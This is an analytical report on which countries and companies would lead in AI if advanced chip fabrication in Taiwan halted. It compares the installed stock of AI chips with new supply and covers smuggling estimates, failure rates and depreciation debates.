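# Who leads in AI if advanced chip production stops: chips already installed against new supply

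## What a halt in advanced chip production would stop

Companies train and run AI models on AI chips, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. A data centre uses thousands of these chips together, and the number a developer can get limits how large a model it can train and how many people can use it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the world's supply, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. The island depends on imported energy and lies in an earthquake zone, and the Chinese government wants to bring it under its rule.

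A fabrication halt is a stop of months or years to most leading-edge fabrication, whatever the cause. Leading-edge fabrication is the manufacture of logic chips (chips that calculate, as opposed to memory) on the most advanced production processes. AI chips already in use would keep running, but a halt would cut the supply of new ones and the growth in computing power that AI developers plan on. Countries and companies would have to rely on the chips they already had and whatever the surviving factories could make.

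### From design to server

Chip design, the first step in the supply chain, is largely an American business. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their chips and have other companies make them. Nvidia's designs accounted for over 66% of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024) attributed to US companies 68% of revenue from chip-design software and the ready-made circuit blocks that go with it. A halt in Taiwan would leave the designers and their software in place, but the designers would have almost nowhere to get their chips made.

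In the next step, fabrication, machines at TSMC's plants print the design in layers onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that workers later cut into dies, which are single pieces of processed silicon, not yet packaged. Production processes are named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations, although the OECD notes that names below about 14 nm are heavily influenced by marketing. AI chips for data centres are made with 3, 4 and 5 nm processes, which require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, use a variant of TSMC's N4 process. When Wccftech published *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain*, virtually all N4 production was in Taiwan, and TSMC's Arizona plant was about to expand its N4 output.

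The memory comes from elsewhere. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Current AI chips cannot run large models well without it, and it is their most expensive component. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make essentially all of it. The largest of the three holds about 57% of the market, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is. South Korea also has by far the most capacity for ordinary memory. The OECD put it at 4.58 million wafers a month in September 2025, compared with 2.37 million in China.

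Advanced packaging then joins the die and memory into one working part. TSMC's main version is called CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The logic die and the HBM stacks lie side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that connects them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. On Nvidia's H100, the processor sits in the middle with six memory stacks around it. TSMC does about 90% of this packaging, according to Akimitsu, so even a die made outside Taiwan may have to be sent there before it can be used.

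The last step is assembly. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* traces the sequence from packaged chip to accelerator board, server and data-centre rack. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, though no one firm controls it as TSMC controls packaging. Chmura, an American consultancy, found that 94% of US GPU imports came from Taiwan as of January 2026.

The world can make only as many AI chips as the scarcest of three inputs allows: logic wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes TSMC as essentially in control of the first two. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic. In a shortage, a government could in principle redirect logic wafers from phones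 and laptops to AI, but it would find no comparable reserve of packaging or memory.

After a halt, working capacity in data centres would keep rising for a while, because finished chips would still be on their way to server assemblers and installation takes further weeks or months after delivery. Unfinished chips would get stuck. According to Epoch AI, at the end of September 2025 Nvidia had Blackwell dies that had been fabricated but not yet packaged. If packaging in Taiwan stopped at such a moment, dies in that state would be useless until someone else could package them.

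### Why figures for Taiwan's share differ

Published figures for Taiwan's share of advanced logic chips range from under 60% to 92%. Most of them are compatible because they are based on different definitions of "advanced", use data from different years, or measure one company's share instead of Taiwan's.

The 92% figure comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which placed 92% of factory capacity for processes below 10 nm in Taiwan and 8% in South Korea. The figures probably describe 2019, the year the American trade body SIA (2021) gave for its statement that all chips below 10 nm came from outside the United States. Akimitsu still uses the 92% figure in August 2026, relying on work from 2021.

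Varadarajan and colleagues repeated the exercise for 2022 with the same cut-off and got a very different result, with 69% for Taiwan, 31% for South Korea and nothing for the United States. The US figure of zero depends partly on labelling. Intel had renamed one of its 10 nm processes "Intel 7", but, as Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* explains, the count apparently still classed it as 10 nm, just outside the cut-off.

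The 62% figure comes from Bloomberg Economics, which drew in part on the work of Varadarajan and colleagues. It is based on where production capacity was located in 2024. If the world lost access to Taiwan's plants, the supply of cutting-edge logic chips would fall by 62% and that of less advanced chips by 31%.

The definitions behind the figures around 90% are less clear. The U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* credits Taiwan with more than 90% of leading-edge chip manufacturing. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, gives the same share for TSMC, which includes whatever the company makes in Arizona or Japan. A narrow definition of "leading-edge" would explain why both figures are so high. *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put about 85%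 of 5 nm capacity in Taiwan.

Taiwan's share is lower with a looser cut-off. Evertiq reported that TrendForce, a market research firm, put Taiwan's share of contract manufacturing at 16 nm and below at 61% in 2022 and expected it to be about 58% in 2025. The OECD uses a 20 nm cut-off and lists 1.55 million wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China for September 2025. Taiwan accounts for 56% of the total for those three, so its share of the world total must be lower.

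A cut of 62% is a fair starting point for a study of the whole economy, where an older Intel or Samsung process can often substitute, but the loss of AI chips in the first months of a halt would be much higher. AI chips need both the newest processes and CoWoS, and apart from Huawei's separate supply chain, they depend almost completely on Taiwan for that combination.

### Stock, flow and a fleet of 100 chips

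A chip from 2020 and a chip from 2026 do very different amounts of work, so simply counting chips is misleading. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which equals the peak 8-bit operations per second of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak rate by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot calculate in 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit rate.

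H100e measures only peak arithmetic, but memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal H100e could therefore differ a good deal in what they can do with their chips.

With a common unit, the rest is bookkeeping. The installed stock is the total computing power of AI chips already delivered and still working. The flow is the computing power of new AI chips delivered in a given period, usually a year. The retirement rate is the share of the stock that stops working, or that owners switch off, each year. Then:

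**next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + deliveries**

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose an owner has 100 identical chips, retires a tenth of the fleet each year, and has expanded at that pace with few past retirements. About 60 of the chips arrived in the last year, and the owner can expect 150 more in the next. The fleet would grow to 240 chips (100 − 10 + 150) in a normal year but shrink to 90 in a halt. Most of the first-year loss is growth that never happens. Retirements reduce the fleet much more slowly, leaving 59 working chips after five years without deliveries.

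If the leader has 100 chips and a rival has 14, the proportion is roughly the real one between the two largest holders. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If neither side receives new chips and each retires a tenth of its fleet every year, the leader has 59 after five years and the rival has 8. The ratio is still seven to one because both fleets shrink at the same rate. But if the rival can make 5 chips a year, a number chosen only for the arithmetic, it has 29 after five years, and the lead shrinks to two to one. A small supply of new chips can therefore narrow the lead considerably, provided that it continues and the larger fleet gets none.

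### Three cases

How much flow survives, and whose, depends on how far the disruption spreads. Three cases cover most of the range.

| Case | Taiwan's factories | Korean memory and regional shipping | China's factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stopped | working | working |
| B | stopped | disrupted | working |
| C | stopped | disrupted | stopped |

An earthquake is the simplest way case A could happen, since it could wreck plants in Taiwan without damaging those in South Korea or China. A blockade could have the same effect without damaging any factories. In Bloomberg Economics' model of a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft keep chips from leaving the island and materials from reaching it, and chip inventories elsewhere run down within weeks. If the plants had stood idle for lack of supplies, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended. Losing energy would have a similar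 effect. Chmura wrote in 2026 that Taiwan faced impending shortages of energy and helium, both of which fabrication needs.

A war, or an energy crisis that also reached South Korea, would turn case A into case B. In Bloomberg Economics' scenario, a Chinese invasion begins with missile strikes and cyberattacks, power and data cables to the plants are cut, and engineers are unwilling to work under siege. The scenario also assumes damage to port capacity in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia, so Korean memory factories might be undamaged but unable to ship. Without HBM, a new source of logic dies outside Taiwan would be of little use for building AI chips.

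Case C requires more disruption than case B. In Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland. Chinese manufacturers run about 30% short of chips, while production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%. Both figures concern chips of every kind, not AI chips specifically. That outcome lies between B and C. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* goes further and argues that a war would disrupt Chinese chip production much less than Taiwan's, because Chinese production would be hard to stop without bombing the factories. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, but this measure covers the whole economy and is weak evidence about the few plants that make AI chips. An embargo on foreign tools,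 spare parts and materials might also stop those plants, though more slowly than bombing would.

Whether the advantage after a halt lies with the country that has the most chips or the one that can still make them may depend on the case. In case C, almost nobody makes new AI chips, and the country with the largest installed stock keeps its lead until the machines wear out or someone rebuilds production capacity. In cases A and B, China still has working factories, while the American designers have lost most of theirs.

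## How many AI chips exist, how old they are and who owns them

Extrapolating from sales through 2025, the AI chips delivered by the end of November 2026 had a combined computing power of roughly 50 million H100e. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million H100e arrived that year. If deliveries kept growing 2.5-fold a year, about 30 million more arrived in the first eleven months of 2026.

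| Year | Delivered during the year (million H100e) | Total since 2022 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | about 5 | about 7 |
| 2025 | about 13 | about 20 |
| 2026, to the end of November | about 30 | about 50 |

The first two rows are sums of the quarterly entries in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and the 2024 row is the remainder.

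A count of large data centers implies a somewhat higher total. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 large sites, running or under construction in July 2026, had a capacity of about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of AI computing power deployed worldwide. That implies a world total of about 44 million, while the extrapolation gives about 35 million for the same month. The higher total would be inflated if the 12 million includes unfinished sites, but faster growth in early 2026 could also explain part of the gap.

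Google's TPUs fit the lower figure better. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which handles TPU production for Google, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. The extrapolation implies that all vendors together delivered about 8 million H100e in a quarter around that time, so TPUs would make up about 25% of deliveries, which is also roughly Google's share of the stock at the end of 2025. All of this is compatible with a true total anywhere between 45 and 60 million.

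Estimates of the total go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026, less than a third of the present estimate.

### From revenue to a number of chips

Chip companies seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data explains the steps for Nvidia, the largest vendor. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter, separately from networking equipment. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia's managers tell investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price.

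As a simplified example, Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from AI computing in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. About 80% of that came from the H100 and the related H200, which sold for about $28,000 each on average. That works out to about 2.8 million chips. Most of the uncertainty is in the price, because large buyers get discounts and Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which cost more.

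Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. The model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and about 2.5 million Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so if Huang's numbers are exact, the model's total is too low by a little under 1 million H100e, or about 5% of what all vendors had sold by then.

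The evidence is thinner for the other vendors. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates spending from Broadcom's statements and price from the cost of the parts. It has the least confidence in its Amazon figures, which depend on one disclosure by the company and on what is known about a few large data centres. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. The 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction for a given chip.

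These figures count chips sold, some of which are not yet working, and that difference matters if production halts. Vendors usually record a sale when they deliver the hardware to their immediate customer, which can be a server assembler, so chips are counted before they are installed. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, told investors in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation if the total delay between sale and operation is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. With the same delays, today's working stock would be about 40 million or 30 million H100e.

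At any moment, chips totalling 10 to 20 million H100e may have left the chip vendor but not yet be running in a data centre. Some would be with server assemblers in Taiwan, where a blockade could trap them even though they already appear in the sales data as American-owned.

Counting unsold inventory would raise the headline figures, which exclude finished chips that Nvidia and other vendors still hold. If production stopped, buyers would take those chips at once.

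The records have two other gaps, both small because deliveries are growing so fast. First, they begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest, and they leave out minor chip designers. Second, they don't subtract retired chips, although Epoch AI assumes that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years. If owners had already scrapped every chip in the 2022 and 2023 records, the total would fall by 1.6 million H100e, or about 3%.

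### The age of the fleet

Josh You reported in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that quarterly deliveries are growing 2.5-fold a year, which doubles them every nine months. Epoch AI finds that they grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 reached the market in volume. The quarterly records show a rise from about 90,000 H100 equivalents in the last three months of 2022 to about 530,000 in the last three months of 2023.

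The finding from the beginning of 2026 that capacity doubled every seven months is consistent with this, because it concerned total capacity since 2022. The total started near zero, so at first it grew faster than the yearly additions did, but its growth has since slowed to nearly the same rate. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, put the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold.

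The growth rate alone is enough to estimate the age of the stock. In the example of the 100 chips, about 60 had arrived in the last year, which leaves 40% older than that. If nobody retires a chip, each further year back multiplies the remainder by 0.4 again:

**share of the stock older than *n* years = 0.4ⁿ**

A stock that doubles every nine months was half its present size nine months ago, so half of today's computing power is less than nine months old. By the same rule, 40% of the stock is more than one year old, 16% more than two years and 6% more than three.

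Old chips make up even less of the fleet than the rule implies, because deliveries grew more than 2.5-fold a year before 2024. Chips from 2022 and 2023 account for about 3% of the total. If growth slowed so that deliveries only doubled each year, new chips would make up a smaller share and the median age would rise to twelve months. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. By July 2026, Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no revenue from it.

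These ages are weighted by computing power. The fleet would look older if each chip counted equally, because older chips are less powerful. An A100 from 2022 counts as about a third of an H100e, and it takes seven or eight A100s to match one Blackwell chip. Computing power is the better measure for a production halt, because the world would lose very little capacity even if every A100 failed in the first year.

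If production stopped, the installed chips would therefore still have most of their working life ahead of them. Without new deliveries, their median age would be about two years and nine months after two years, and three years and nine months after three. Epoch AI expects chips to reach the end of their lives after three to six years, so half of the computing power would not be well inside that range until three years into a halt. How owners could extend that range depends on failure rates and repairs.

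The date of a halt also matters because the industry is growing so fast. If production stopped nine months later, each country would be left with about twice as much computing power, provided that growth continued and each country's share stayed the same. A rival making its own chips at a fixed rate would then need about twice as long to catch up.

### Five companies own most of the stock

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

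Google had the most, with about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, and Meta had about 2.3 million. If the five companies together had 71% of the 20 million, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had about 7 million combined. The other 6 million or so belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), to Chinese companies, and to a large group of buyers that Epoch AI does not break down.

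The split between companies is less certain than the total. Nvidia often tells investors what share of its data-centre revenue comes from "large cloud providers" or "hyperscalers". Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data takes the first phrase to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and the second to mean those four plus Meta. To divide the revenue further, Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Google's figure has a different basis because Google also designs the TPUs it buys through Broadcom.

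Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely. It credits a data centre to the technology company behind it even if outside investors own part of the hardware through a joint venture, or if the chips are collateral for a loan. It counts chips rented by an AI developer as the cloud company's. By this definition, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the computing power they use, and their position if chip production stopped would depend on their rental contracts. The hyperscalers use a good part of their chips for other purposes, such as choosing the posts and advertisements shown on Instagram.

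### Location, ownership and China's share

The American share of 72% covers chips located in the United States, whoever owns them, whereas the five hyperscalers' 71% is a share by ownership. Epoch AI derives the American share and China's 10% from customs records, and includes the chips that China makes itself. With a total of 50 million H100e, these shares give about 36 million in the United States, 5 million in China and 9 million elsewhere.

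Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) announced a different data set, in which Chinese companies own just over 5% of the stock. Both estimates can be right. The 5% share includes chips that vendors sold to companies based in China, mainly Huawei's own chips and the weaker models that Nvidia and AMD designed to comply with American export controls. It excludes smuggled chips, which Nvidia recorded as sales to buyers in other countries, so they appear in the world total under other owners.

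Smuggling can account for most of the gap. Just over 5% of 20 million is a little more than 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000, or about 3% of the world stock, which raises the Chinese share to between 8% and 9%. Customs records could include some of these chips, because the smuggling breaks American law and Chinese officials have no obvious reason to hide the imports. The remaining one or two percentage points may come from foreign companies' chips in China, deliveries in 2026, or the margins of error.

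The difference between where chips are and who owns them matters more outside China. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, so the 72% figure leaves out some computing power that American companies control. Chinese companies keep most of their own chips at home but also rent computing power in other countries, which American rules generally allow. Neither location nor ownership counts those rented chips as Chinese, and the companies renting them out could cut off access within hours in a conflict over Taiwan.

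China's share was larger in older figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the United States at about 75% of the total performance in its data set and China at 15%. That data set consisted of individual clusters, so the drop from 15% to 10% may reflect a change in method as much as a real decline.

The largest data centres also suggest a wide American lead. Three of the world's top 60 are Chinese, according to Liang's article. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

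### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of computing power into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, with about 160,000 arriving in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025 (the yearly figures are also medians, so they do not add up exactly).

To measure chip smuggling into China, Epoch AI separately estimated how many smuggled chips leave the legal supply chain and how many reach users in China. It ran thousands of simulations with different values for the unknowns.

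On the supply side, Epoch AI listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up about nine tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000. Epoch AI reduced these figures because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

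The other estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where selling such chips is legal. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range of seller numbers by a range of yearly sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate was 700,000. The final figure combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the supply-side one, whose evidence includes specific quantities.

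The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate of diverted chips. Epoch assumes that the public record captures about a quarter of them, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It chose the central value partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and there is no strong reason to expect chip smuggling to be detected as often as those crimes.

Other estimates agree with Epoch AI's, but they offer limited support because they share a method. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on that work. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure into 2025 to get 452,000 H100e. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. That is close to Epoch AI's median of about 466,000 chips. Epoch AI's figure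 in H100e is higher, at 660,000, because many of the chips were Blackwells, which each count as more than one H100e.

Trade statistics offer more independent evidence. Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares both countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. This single route would then account for more than a quarter of the median estimate, though some of these chips probably also appear in the list of alleged cases.

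Chips just outside the mainland add to the uncertainty. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. An H200 counts as one H100e, so these chips would nearly equal the median estimate for two years of smuggling.

The size of the American lead depends on how many chips were smuggled into China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025 through legal imports and its own production. Adding the low estimate for smuggling brings China's total to about 1.5 million, and the United States, with 72% of the world total, would have had about ten times as much. The high estimate brings China's total to 2.8 million, which would reduce the American lead to about five to one.

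## How long existing clusters keep working

Once owners could no longer replace broken machines, the American lead in installed chips would depend on how many of those chips kept running. Debates about this often use "depreciation" for three separate processes: hardware breaks, accountants write off a chip's cost over a set number of years (its "useful life"), and a chip loses market value when better ones appear, even if it runs as well as when it was new.

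In a halt, chips would continue to fail, and repairs would become harder. The useful life assigned to chips in accounting would stop mattering to operations, because a chip with a book value of zero runs as fast as any other of its type. Obsolescence would slow, since no better chips would arrive. Owners today often switch off working chips to free space and electricity for newer models, so in a halt they could keep chips running past the age at which they now retire them.

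### Failures in large clusters

The most quoted failure rate comes from Meta's training report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained a large language model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory. Scaled up to a year, that gives:

**(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9% a year**

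Adding the other GPU faults on Meta's list, such as errors in the small memory on the processor itself, would raise the figure to 11%.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that the 9% annual rate is based on Meta's count of interrupted jobs, and that most GPU memory errors clear up after a restart. All 16,384 GPUs worked in step, so one fault stopped the whole job, and Meta recorded an interruption whether the GPU recovered within minutes or never worked again. If 9% of a fleet did fail permanently each year, about 62% would be left after five years.

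Recent chips can work around many memory faults. If a row of memory goes bad, an A100 or H100 substitutes a spare row at the next reset. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found 24 memory errors that normal error correction could not fix among the 608 H100s of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Substituting a row worked in 16 cases, and with other safeguards the system coped with 92% of the errors. But each chip has a limited number of spare rows, so this protection may weaken with age.

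A few bad machines can also cause many interruptions. In a later Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for that job. About 30% came from GPU processors or their memory. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 3% a year, calculated the same way as the 9%. The engineers had fixed specific faults in the processors and become quicker at isolating faulty GPUs, which left memory as the largest single cause.

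Failure rates may not be falling, however. Salpekar and colleagues also report that at 100,000 GPUs Meta saw a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as many per GPU as in the 32,000-GPU job. If processors and memory caused the same share of those failures, the annual rate would be back at about 9%.

Counts of replaced GPUs are better evidence of permanent loss, but they are scarce. According to Zeoli, Delta's operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the H100. Two replacements are so few that, by the usual statistical test, the true H100 rate could be anywhere between 0.1% and 3% a year. Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than most, with average utilisation of 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. A company short of chips would run them much harder.

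Older fleets have had mixed results. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, an Nvidia chip from the late 2010s, at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. Zeoli reports that only 0.4% of them had a double-bit memory error, which normal error correction cannot repair. The laboratory's earlier Titan supercomputer did much worse. *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of failure times, analyses 19,319 of Titan's GPUs over nearly seven years. The first failure was a double-bit error for 3,093 of them and a lost connection to the rest of the computer for 1,127, which together make up 22% of the GPUs, or at least 3% a year. Some of these failures were surely temporary. Titan's chips had no spare memory rows, so a single memory error could take a GPU out of service until someone reset it.

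### Early faults and old age

Failure rates change over a machine's life and are often high in new clusters. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes a training system on newly introduced AI chips, reports that the share of chips available for work rose over several months, from 86.3% in the first to 98.3% in the last. Half of the world's AI computing power is less than nine months old, so part of the fleet would still have such problems when a halt began. Repairing those machines would use up spare parts early in the halt.

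Wear is harder to predict because no one has yet run a large fleet of H100s for eight years. Other server parts do age. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) cites an earlier study of Google's disk drives, in which annual failures rose from 1.7% in the first year to more than 8.6% in the third. Unlike GPUs, disk drives have moving parts, so this justifies only some caution about the later years of a halt.

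The best evidence on old GPUs is more encouraging. For *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) bought 128 second-hand V100s, a model first sold in 2017, and ran them for a year. They logged 58 incidents, but only eight involved a part that had failed permanently, and only one of those parts was a GPU. That is a failure rate of 0.8% for GPUs that had already been used for a full service life in a commercial data centre. The team had stress-tested the chips and rejected weak ones before building the cluster, so the rate for an untested fleet of that age would be higher.

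Some writers give much shorter lifespans. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, estimates one to three years and blames constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance. Zeoli traced this claim to one 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Alphabet's head of infrastructure has since said that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilisation. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the data from Delta, whose operators replaced four A100s in 895 days. If A100s lasted two years on average, they would have had to replace hundreds.

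### Useful lives in company accounts

The largest owners write off their servers over five to six years. Three or four years used to be common, but Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have all lengthened the period, most of them more than once (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*).

| Company | Useful life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some equipment | cut from 6 in early 2025 |
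| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | lengthened in early 2025 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | see below |
| Alphabet | 6 years | none reported in June 2026 |

The figures for Microsoft and Alphabet come from 李's *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It also reports that investors expect other companies to follow Amazon. In July, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reported that Microsoft had moved in the opposite direction by extending data centre lifespans, although these can refer to buildings as well as servers.

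Amazon attributed its cut to the faster development of AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million, mostly to write off equipment it had decided to retire early.

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, argues that these periods are far too long. *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* reports that he thinks the hardware becomes obsolete in two to three years. He estimates that the big technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Jarc, an analyst quoted in Fortune (2025), gave an even shorter estimate of one to two years, noting that Nvidia now releases new chips every year instead of every 18 to 24 months.

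Nvidia replied in a seven-page memo to analysts that customers still make heavy use of the A100, a chip released in 2020. *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia and CoreWeave both defend useful lives of four to six years. Burry called the point about the A100 a straw man. According to *"Big Short" Investor Burry Responds to NVIDIA Memo*, he is concerned that newer chips could become functionally obsolete between 2026 and 2028.

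Cooper doubts that the accounting is improper. A useful life is how long a particular company expects to use its equipment, so two companies can set different lives for the same server without either being wrong. If a company chooses too long a life, it must later report higher costs or a loss. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, takes a position between the two sides. The fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment was worth the money.

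The effect of a halt can be estimated without settling this dispute, because both Burry's two to three years and the five or six years in the accounts are based on normal chip supply. Burry's figure is a forecast of how quickly better chips will make today's uneconomic, which depends on Nvidia releasing better chips and factories being able to make them. That condition fails without Taiwan's factories. An owner with no replacement on order would keep using a server after its book value reached zero.

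### Rents and resale prices of old chips

Rental prices in 2026 show that old chips can become more expensive when new ones are scarce. Zeoli reports that renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. By October 2025 a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour, which looked like the rapid loss of value that Burry had in mind. Then demand exceeded supply, and the price reached $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* surveyed rental companies that spring and found that half had no H100s or H200s left to rent. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

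The A100 has a longer record. Amazon first rented it out at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and it now rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. Akash, a marketplace for rented computing power, listed it at $1.49 in November 2026. Zeoli estimates that electricity and data-centre space for one A100 cost about $0.40 an hour, so the owner of a six-year-old chip still earns around three times what it costs to run. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029, when the oldest A100s will be nine years old.

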